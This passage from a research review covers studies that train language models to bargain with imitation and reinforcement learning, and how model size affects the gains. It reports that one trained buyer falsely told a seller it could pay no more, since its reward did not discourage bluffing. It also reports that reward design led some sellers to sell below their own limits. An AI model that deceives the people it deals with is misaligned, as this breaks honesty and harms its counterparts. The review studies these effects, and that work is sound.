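Suppose the model tries to buy the bicycle eight times, with limits of $60 and $100, and always earns the 1.5 points for form and consistency. The average reward in this example is 1.7 and the standard deviation is 0.25.

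| Result | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | 4 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Buys at $92 | 2 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Buys at $80 | 1 | 2.0 | +1.2 |
| Buys at $72 | 1 | 2.2 | +2.0 |

Training would reinforce whatever the model did to get the $72 price. It would neither encourage nor discourage paying $92, because half of the attempts did worse.

### Gains from imitation, and their loss

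These are the results against GPT-4.1 on the 400 items where a worthwhile deal was possible. The last column again counts failed negotiations as zero.

| Model and role | Stage | Surplus share | Deal rate | Share × rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B buyer | Untrained | 22.4% | 70.0% | 15.7% |
| | After imitation | 40.8% | 86.3% | 35.2% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 69.8% | 14.2% |
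| 8B seller | Untrained | 32.5% | 80.0% | 26.0% |
| | After imitation | 60.6% | 70.3% | 42.5% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 31.7% | 78.3% | 24.8% |
| 14B buyer | Untrained | 23.3% | 97.3% | 22.7% |
| | After imitation | 44.8% | 71.8% | 32.1% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 22.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| 14B seller | Untrained | 39.4% | 97.3% | 38.3% |
| | After imitation | 58.0% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
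| | After reinforcement learning | 40.2% | 99.0% | 39.8% |

Imitation training roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most cases but usually led to fewer deals. The 14B seller lost so many deals that it ended up worse off. The 8B buyer improved on both measures, probably because it had been too weak to bargain coherently before. Reinforcement learning then returned the models almost exactly to their original performance.

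The gains from imitation held against OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used in either stage of training. With failed negotiations included, the 8B buyer's share of the surplus against o3-mini rose from 7% to 29%, and the 8B seller's rose from 17% to 37%. The 14B seller again did worse. On the cheapest fifth of items, the 8B buyer's share rose from 1.8% to 31.5%, close to its share on expensive items. Bergemann and colleagues infer that the models had learned to scale their offers to an item's value, since memorised prices wouldn't transfer like this.

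### The conflict in the reward

Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward. Walking away always scores zero for surplus, while an acceptable deal nearly always scores more, so training favours closing deals. A bad sale also gets the same surplus score as a sensible refusal. A seller who accepts $50 for the bicycle despite a $60 minimum scores zero for surplus and can still earn full marks for consistency.

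The 8B seller's mistakes fit this account. When no price was acceptable to both sides, it sold to GPT-4.1 below its own limit 4% of the time before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%. The 14B seller almost never made this mistake at any stage.

A bias towards closing also fits the 14B seller's surplus results. Its deal rate doubled, and the extra deals more than made up for its smaller share of the surplus. But that bias can't explain the 8B buyer, which made fewer deals and also got a smaller share. The last column of the table is essentially the surplus part of the reward, averaged over negotiations with a zone. Reinforcement learning lowered it in three of the four cases, so those models got worse at part of what they were rewarded for, even against the opponent they had practised with.

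The other parts of the reward may be responsible, since they make up 1.5 of the 2.5 available points. A model that settles quickly has fewer chances to write a faulty command or make inconsistent offers. A negotiation that ran past the length limit also scored zero overall. Bergemann and colleagues call the work a pilot study and propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond a model's limit and more varied opponents.

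### Trained small models against the leading ones

The five models from the tournament had bargained with GPT-4.1 over the same 400 items, so their results are directly comparable. This table shows share multiplied by rate.

| Model | Buying from GPT-4.1 | Selling to GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 54.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.9% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.0% | 58.0% |
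| Qwen3-8B after imitation | 35.2% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-14B after imitation | 32.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9% | 56.2% |

The two trained buyers beat DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 on surplus share alone. When failures are counted, they fall slightly behind those models but stay ahead of Flash. As sellers, they trail all five comparison models. Imitation therefore brought an 8-billion-parameter buyer close to the middle of the leading group of 2025, but still far behind o3.

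It also needed a large model to imitate. The small models could carry out R1's strategy, but this experiment doesn't show that they could have found it without R1.

### Rewards computed from the deal

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, skipped the imitation stage and got much better results from reinforcement learning. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and software stopped it from selling below its cost.

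A reward is verifiable if a program can calculate it from the outcome, without anyone judging the conversation. For a deal at price P, with a buyer's budget of B and a seller's cost of C, the reward was

(B − P)/|B − C|.

When a zone exists, the reward for a deal is the buyer's share of the surplus. When the zone is empty, any deal scores below zero, so the best choice is to walk away, which scores zero. Offers over budget and badly formatted replies scored −1. Unlike Bergemann and colleagues' reward, this one distinguishes a sensible refusal from a bad purchase.

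The buyer practised on 802 Amazon products, using GRPO with groups of eight, and played about 30,000 negotiations over 60 updates. Its opening offers started close to its budget but fell sharply during the first 12 updates. By update 20 they were so low that sellers often refused to deal, and the deal rate reached its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and the deal rate recovered. After update 30 it lowered them again but still closed about 90% of the possible deals, in longer conversations.

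One test item was a cologne with a list price of $70, a buyer's budget of $56 and a cost to the seller of $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and said this was its maximum. It captured none of the surplus. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, and said it could go no higher. That claim was false, and nothing in the reward discouraged bluffing. The seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus.

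Liu and colleagues attribute the late improvement to growing persuasive skill, but they didn't test this by removing the messages or giving the untrained model the same offers. The cologne buyer's words were plain, while its opening offer had dropped from 89% of its budget to 18%. Better timing of offers could account for much of the improvement. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain game, removing language barely changed how flagship models divided the profit.

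The next table gives average rewards on 128 products that the buyer hadn't trained on. The buyer had trained against the Qwen seller but not the GPT-5.4 seller.

| Buyer | Parameters | Against Qwen seller | Against GPT-5.4 seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained Qwen3 | 30 billion | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Undisclosed | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 0.34 | 0.11 |
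| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 671 billion | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Untrained Qwen3 | 30 billion | 0.01 | −0.27 |

The trained buyer scored about twice as much as GPT-5.4 against both sellers, so it had learned more than its practice partner's weaknesses. However, its tactics lost it more deals with the tougher seller, where it closed 75%, compared with 92% with Qwen. GPT-5.4 closed about 91% with either seller.

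Liu and colleagues also instructed the Qwen seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse nearly everything. The trained buyer still did best, with average rewards of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.12. The paper gives two different scores for GPT-5.4 against the insulting seller, 0.13 and 0.23, but both are far below the trained buyer's 0.50.

### One seller and three buyers

Several of the same researchers then trained a seller. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the seller negotiated with three buyers in separate, private conversations. It could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it couldn't bargain fully with everyone. One buyer could always pay at least the list price, another 65% to 80% of it, and the last 40% to 55%. All three had to open at 25% to 30% of the list price, which hid who could pay the most. The researchers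 used the trained buyer from the earlier study to play the buyers.

The seller started from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its reward was its profit as a fraction of the gap between its cost and the list price, capped at 1. Selling below cost or breaking the format scored −1.

Training fixed the worst errors first. The share of negotiations in which the seller tried to sell below cost fell from about 25% to 0.5% in 12 updates. By update 30, the seller was closing more deals, though still at prices near cost. It started to hold out for high prices only after that, and by update 72 it was capturing about 68% of the gap in its completed deals.

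A stroller bag cost the seller $18.75 and was listed at $34.99. The untrained seller talked to one buyer and sold it for $19. The trained seller quoted the full list price to all three buyers. Two barely raised their bids, but the other went from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted.

Liu and colleagues tested the seller on new products in the training market and in a changed market with five buyers, nine messages, free opening offers and more varied budgets. These are its average rewards alongside those of untrained models:

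| Seller | Parameters | Training market | Changed market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained Qwen3 | 30 billion | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | Undisclosed | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Kimi K2.6, reasoning | 1 trillion | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Untrained Qwen3 | 30 billion | −0.15 | 0.06 |

In the training market, the trained seller made 99.5% of its deals with the richest buyer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its ability to tell buyers apart from cues in the conversation. But only the richest buyer in that market can pay more than 80% of the list price, so a seller that holds out for more than that will find that buyer without reading any cues.

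Results from the changed market support this simpler explanation. Budgets there had no fixed gaps, and the trained seller's rate of dealing with the richest buyer fell to 70.7%. GPT-5.1 without reasoning reached 69.1% while contacting only 1.1 buyers on average, because the highest opening bid usually came from the richest buyer. The trained seller still earned more than GPT-5.1 with high reasoning by getting much better prices on fewer deals, but its lead shrank from nearly five times GPT-5.1's reward to about a third more. The supposedly unfamiliar buyers were versions of one model from a single training run, so the study doesn't show how the seller would do against another company's model.

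### What beating a larger model can show

Liu and colleagues conclude from the multi-buyer results that targeted training is "a more effective driver of utility than raw parameter scaling". Their comparisons pit a small model with thousands of practice negotiations against large models with none. A fair test of size would include a large model with the same practice. The earlier study's results against the Qwen seller show what is missing:

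| Model | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 0.11 | Not tested |

Training added about 0.75 to the smaller model's score, while using a model with nearly eight times as many parameters added 0.10. For a company choosing between those two changes, training is clearly better for this task. But the larger model's score without training doesn't show whether size would still matter after training. If training also raised the larger model to 0.77, size would no longer matter in this test, but if training raised it to 0.90, size would matter about as much as before.

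Results from the untrained models suggest that size helps. In the test against the Qwen seller and in both multi-buyer markets, Qwen3 improved at each step from 4 billion to 30 billion to 235 billion parameters. When OpenAI's gpt-oss bought from the Qwen seller using reasoning, the 20-billion-parameter model scored 0.12 and the 120-billion-parameter model scored 0.23. These gains are small compared with the effect of training.

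Neither study compares training with simpler ways of changing strategy. A prompt could tell GPT-5.4 to open at a fifth of its budget, or a fixed rule like OG-Narrator's could set its prices. If either change closed most of the gap, it would mean the larger models had lacked advice rather than an ability that requires training.

Bergemann and colleagues trained both their 8B and 14B models. After imitation training, the 8B model did better against GPT-4.1 than the untrained 14B model in both roles, and it stayed ahead even when the 14B model was also trained by imitation. This is weak evidence against a benefit from size, because the 14B seller had become so selective that it lost half its deals, and the two models were trained with different learning rates and batch sizes. The researchers avoid comparing across sizes.

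Together, the experiments give strong evidence that training can change a model's strategy without changing its size, and that the new strategy can earn more, including against unfamiliar opponents. Liu and colleagues' buyer found its strategy from rewards alone, so a model doesn't need to be very large, or to copy a very large one, to discover how to bargain well in a narrow setting. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether a larger model would gain more from the same practice, by training models of several sizes in the same way.

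## The same training at four model sizes

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Pedro Tabacof and Sagar Joglekar gave four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model the same practice as sellers and compared each with the same model before that practice. The results show how much the training adds at each size and whether larger models gain more from it. The models have 2.3 billion, 4.5 billion, 12 billion and 31 billion effective parameters. For the two smallest, the counts leave out large lookup tables that take up memory but add little calculation.

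### The contract game

A seller and a buyer have twelve rounds to negotiate a contract with seven to ten terms, and the seller speaks first. Three to five of the terms are distributive, such as price. On the rest, each side has its own randomly chosen preference, so trading across them can benefit both. Each side also has secret random weights for how much each term matters to it. In each turn, a player writes a few sentences and then either accepts or proposes terms. A shared record lists every term that either side has named.

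A program scores the final contract from 0, the seller's worst possible, to 1, its best. Suppose price carries 60% of a seller's weight, delivery 30% and warranty 10%. A contract with a price halfway between the seller's worst and best, its preferred delivery date and the worst warranty scores

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.60.

A negotiation that ends without a deal scores −0.3. During training, the program also subtracted up to 0.05 for unreadable moves and up to 0.05 for running past the ninth round. Even the worst contract scores higher than no deal, so a seller in this game should never walk away. The scores therefore can't measure a weakness like that of GPT-4.1, which sometimes sold to o3 below its own limit.

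In one test negotiation over a used car, the buyer offered $40,000 for a sedan with a premium interior. The seller, a trained 12B model, agreed to the price on condition that the deal included annual servicing and accessories. The buyer kept the servicing but dropped the accessories, and the seller accepted without asking for anything in return. Sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations often did this.

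Tabacof and Joglekar trained the sellers with GRPO, the method that Bergemann and colleagues used, running 128 practice negotiations per update against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. They then tested the sellers against two leading models that had not been used in training, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. They drew 64 sets of preferences for each of nine kinds of deal, eight of which had appeared in training, and ran each set against both buyers, for 1,152 negotiations per seller. Every version of a seller faced the same negotiations, so the researchers could compare the versions' results on the same contract, as Anthropic did with the items in Project Deal.

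### Why the learning rate matters

The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's parameters. Tabacof and Joglekar first trained all four sizes for 104 updates at a rate of 0.000001. They then trained a fresh copy of each model at three times that rate and tested it after 56 updates. The gain for the 12B model at the triple rate is calculated from its scores, and the other gains are as published.

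| Parameters | Untrained | Shared rate | Gain | Triple rate | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | +0.001 | 0.460 | +0.037 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | +0.023 | 0.518 | +0.089 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | +0.063 | 0.601 | +0.076 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | +0.078 | 0.623 | +0.080 |

At the shared rate, the gain rises steadily with size. The smallest model changed a little. It got better terms in the deals it closed, but its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9%, which cancelled the improvement and made the model seem unable to learn.

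Tripling the rate broke the pattern. The 4.5B model gained the most, and only the 2.3B model was clearly behind the others. With half as many updates, both small models also did better than they had at the shared rate, while the two larger models did about the same.

The same learning rate evidently trains some models more than others. Tabacof and Joglekar measured how far each model's word choices had drifted from their starting point. At the shared rate, the 31B model had drifted more than five times as far as the 2.3B model. *GOPO* (2026) describes a similar effect in Qwen3 models, where the 4B and 8B versions drifted as far as the 1.7B version in about half as many steps.

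The learning rate can greatly affect results even at one model size. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), GRPO training on mathematics at five different rates produced scores from 8.6% to 18.9% on unfamiliar problems. But small models don't always need higher rates. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) covers a different method, which trains on preferences between answers. The best rate for that method was twice as high for a 3B Llama model as for a 1B one.

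Higher learning rates can also make a model worse. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, trained a 4B model to operate web pages. It succeeded 49% of the time before GRPO, 33% after training at a learning rate of 0.00001, and never after training at twice that rate. A fair test of whether larger models learn more would require finding the best learning rate for each size, and trying two rates per size isn't enough to do that.

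### What remains of the size effect

Larger models had higher final scores at both rates. At the triple rate, training widened the gap between the 2.3B and 31B models from 0.120 to 0.163, because the smallest model gained least. The gap between the 4.5B and 31B models narrowed slightly, from 0.113 to 0.105. So size still mattered after training, but training didn't make it matter much more except for the smallest model.

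In this game, whether targeted training does more for a bargainer than extra parameters depends on which models you compare. The trained 12B seller outscored the untrained 31B one, 0.601 to 0.542, which fits Liu and colleagues' conclusion that training does more. But the trained 2.3B seller scored only 0.460, well below the untrained 12B model's 0.525.

Tabacof and Joglekar also had the two leading models sell under the same rules. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.504. The trained 12B model beat both by nearly 0.1, and the trained 4.5B model, which fits on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card, roughly matched them. However, the 12B model had already scored as high as the leading models before training, so training can explain only its lead over them.

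Oddly, an untrained 12B model keeps up with models that are much more capable in general. Terra, at least, wasn't worse at finding good contracts. Its contracts were worth 1.211 to the two sides together, compared with 1.171 for the untrained 12B model's, but it left more of that value to the buyer. That could be the sort of agreeableness that Bergemann and colleagues blame for many bargaining failures.

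### What the larger sellers learned to do

Untrained sellers usually began with small talk. Depending on their size, they named a specific term in their first message in 0.4% to 26% of negotiations. After training at the triple rate, the 12B seller did so 77% of the time and the 31B seller nearly always. On average, these two named over six terms, or about 70% of the contract. Their openings would have scored about 0.75 if the buyer had accepted them, about 0.13 more than the deals they reached.

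This looks like anchoring, and final agreements between language models tend to follow the opening offer. But a strong opening can't be the only way to improve, because the 4.5B seller gained the most from training and named terms in its first message only 21% of the time. Tabacof and Joglekar point out that testing the effect of the opening would require sellers with a fixed opening.

Much of what the sellers gained came from the buyers. At the shared rate, the buyer's loss equalled 88% of the 12B seller's gain and 93% of the 31B seller's, and the total value of the contracts barely changed. At the triple rate, the buyer's loss was about half of the seller's gain, so these sellers also found contracts worth more in total. For the 12B and 31B sellers, at least three-quarters of the gain at either rate came from distributive terms such as price.

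### A gain against only one buyer

Tabacof and Joglekar trained one more copy of the 2.3B model, at ten times the shared rate. It scored 0.473 on average, higher than at the triple rate and 0.050 above the untrained model. Its score rose by 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra but fell by 0.012 against Claude Sonnet 5, which is indistinguishable from no change. Both of its practice partners were GPT models, so it probably learned to exploit something they share with Terra. But there was only one test buyer from each company, so the cause could also be something particular to Terra or Sonnet 5.

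It negotiated crudely. In negotiations that failed, it repeated the same refusal to concede for all twelve rounds, much like He and colleagues' stubborn bargainer. Over half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and 92% contained fragments of computer code. Its deal rate fell to 88%. In the deals it did close, all of its gain came from the buyer.

Heavy training doesn't always have this effect. The 31B seller trained at triple the rate drifted further from its original word choices than the 2.3B model trained at ten times the rate, yet it did equally well against both buyers. A test with only GPT buyers would have made the 2.3B model look much more successful than it was.

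### How much of the pattern is due to size

Tabacof and Joglekar are right not to fit a scaling law to their results, because they trained each version only once. Their error margins account for variation in which contracts appeared in the test, but not for variation between training runs. The 31B model's score rose by 0.056 between two tests of the same run, which is more than some of the differences between model sizes.

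The models' design also changes between 4.5B and 12B: the two larger models lack the lookup tables used in the smaller ones. About half of the rise in gains at the shared rate occurs between these two sizes, as does 0.096 of the 0.120 difference in untrained scores between the smallest and largest models. If the larger models do better because of their design, the study is much weaker evidence about scale than it seems. The gains rise a little within each pair of similarly built models, from 2.3B to 4.5B and from 12B to 31B, but neither rise is well established.

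Computation also varied. Every size had the same number of updates at a given rate, but an update to the 31B model takes 6 to 13 times as much computation as one to the 2.3B model, depending on how you count parameters. The small models might have gained more from an equal amount of computation.

The pattern was weaker in used-car sales, the one kind of deal the sellers hadn't practised. The two largest models still scored highest, but the 2.3B sellers beat the 4.5B ones at both rates. The 31B model gained less than 0.01 from training at either rate. With only 128 negotiations per seller, a gain of 0.03 could easily have gone undetected. The researchers had planned to double that number if the result was unclear, but didn't because of the cost.

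All four models come from one family, so another company's models might respond differently to the training. The experiment also had no scripted seller for comparison, so it is hard to know how much skill a score of 0.6 represents. A program that proposed a fixed contract and waited might have scored well against these buyers, as simple price rules have done elsewhere.

Details of the test can affect scores more than training does. An early version of the test software removed the seller's words before the buyer saw them, among other faults. Correcting these faults moved some scores by up to about 0.4, more than four times the largest gain from training.

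### Whether training teaches or selects

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. The usual test is to give both the trained and untrained models many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only selects among things the model could already do, the untrained model should catch up once it has enough attempts.

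*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning helped models solve mathematics, programming and visual problems in fewer attempts but did not let them solve new ones. On one set of mathematics problems, training a 7B model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised its success rate on a single attempt from 10.2% to 25.1%. With 256 attempts, the model solved 69.1% of the problems before this training and 68.3% after it. Longer training raised the single-attempt rate further but lowered the 256-attempt rate to 63.9%. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did let it solve new problems.

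*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found that, on mathematics problems, the trained models' top choice of token differed from the original model's at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the new token was nearly always among the original's top five. Changing only those tokens in the original model's output raised its accuracy to match the trained model's.

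Still, the original model might almost never produce a whole series of moves, even if each one is plausible. If a seller has a 20% chance of making the right move in each of ten rounds, it will get all ten right about once in ten million negotiations. Training that makes the whole sequence routine has arguably taught the seller something, even though it could already make each move.

Evidence from tasks with many steps supports this objection. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. The advantage came mainly after mistakes and late in a task, while individual moves were no better on average. It shrank or vanished when the models had few turns. A bargainer trained this way might get better at recovering from a bad concession without making better first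 offers.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested models on 100 questions that need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. The trained model solved five that the original couldn't solve in 64 attempts, and failed one that the original solved. The researchers take this as proof of new capability, but a five-to-one split would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

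Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both sides can be right, depending on what the model can do before training. If the model sometimes succeeds, training makes success more common. If it has all the component skills but never combines them, training has nothing to reward until the model is shown a few complete solutions. Some small models in Qu's experiments had mastered every component but learned nothing from reinforcement learning alone. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise reports that training produced new combinations of skills only in models that already had the separate skills.

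If the selection account holds for bargaining, scale would matter even when training is inexpensive. Larger models would start with a wider range of strategies, so training could select from more good ones, while a small model might need to imitate a stronger model. Tabacof and Joglekar favour this explanation of their results.

A model may learn a strategy more easily if it already uses it often, because each training update then includes more examples. In the paper's figures, the untrained 31B seller opened about a quarter of its test negotiations by naming terms, which would mean about 33 examples per update. The untrained 2.3B seller did so once in 250 negotiations, or about one example every two updates. But the 12B seller started at just 2.4% and reached 77% at the triple rate, while the 4.5B seller started at 4.4% and reached only 21%. So how often a model already uses a strategy isn't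 the only thing that determines whether it learns that strategy in training.

If training can teach new strategies, a small model's starting habits would limit it less, and enough practice at a suitable learning rate might close more of the gap. The 2.3B model's failure at the shared rate would then be weak evidence of what it could eventually learn. Size might still matter because larger models learn faster or keep track of more terms.

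Researchers could decide between these accounts by having an untrained small seller negotiate each contract many times and checking whether its best results match those of the trained version. This test is simple in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, but in bargaining the best of 64 results might just be the one where the buyer happened to be most generous. The researchers would have to replay the seller's best offers against the same buyer several times to see whether the strategy was good or only lucky.
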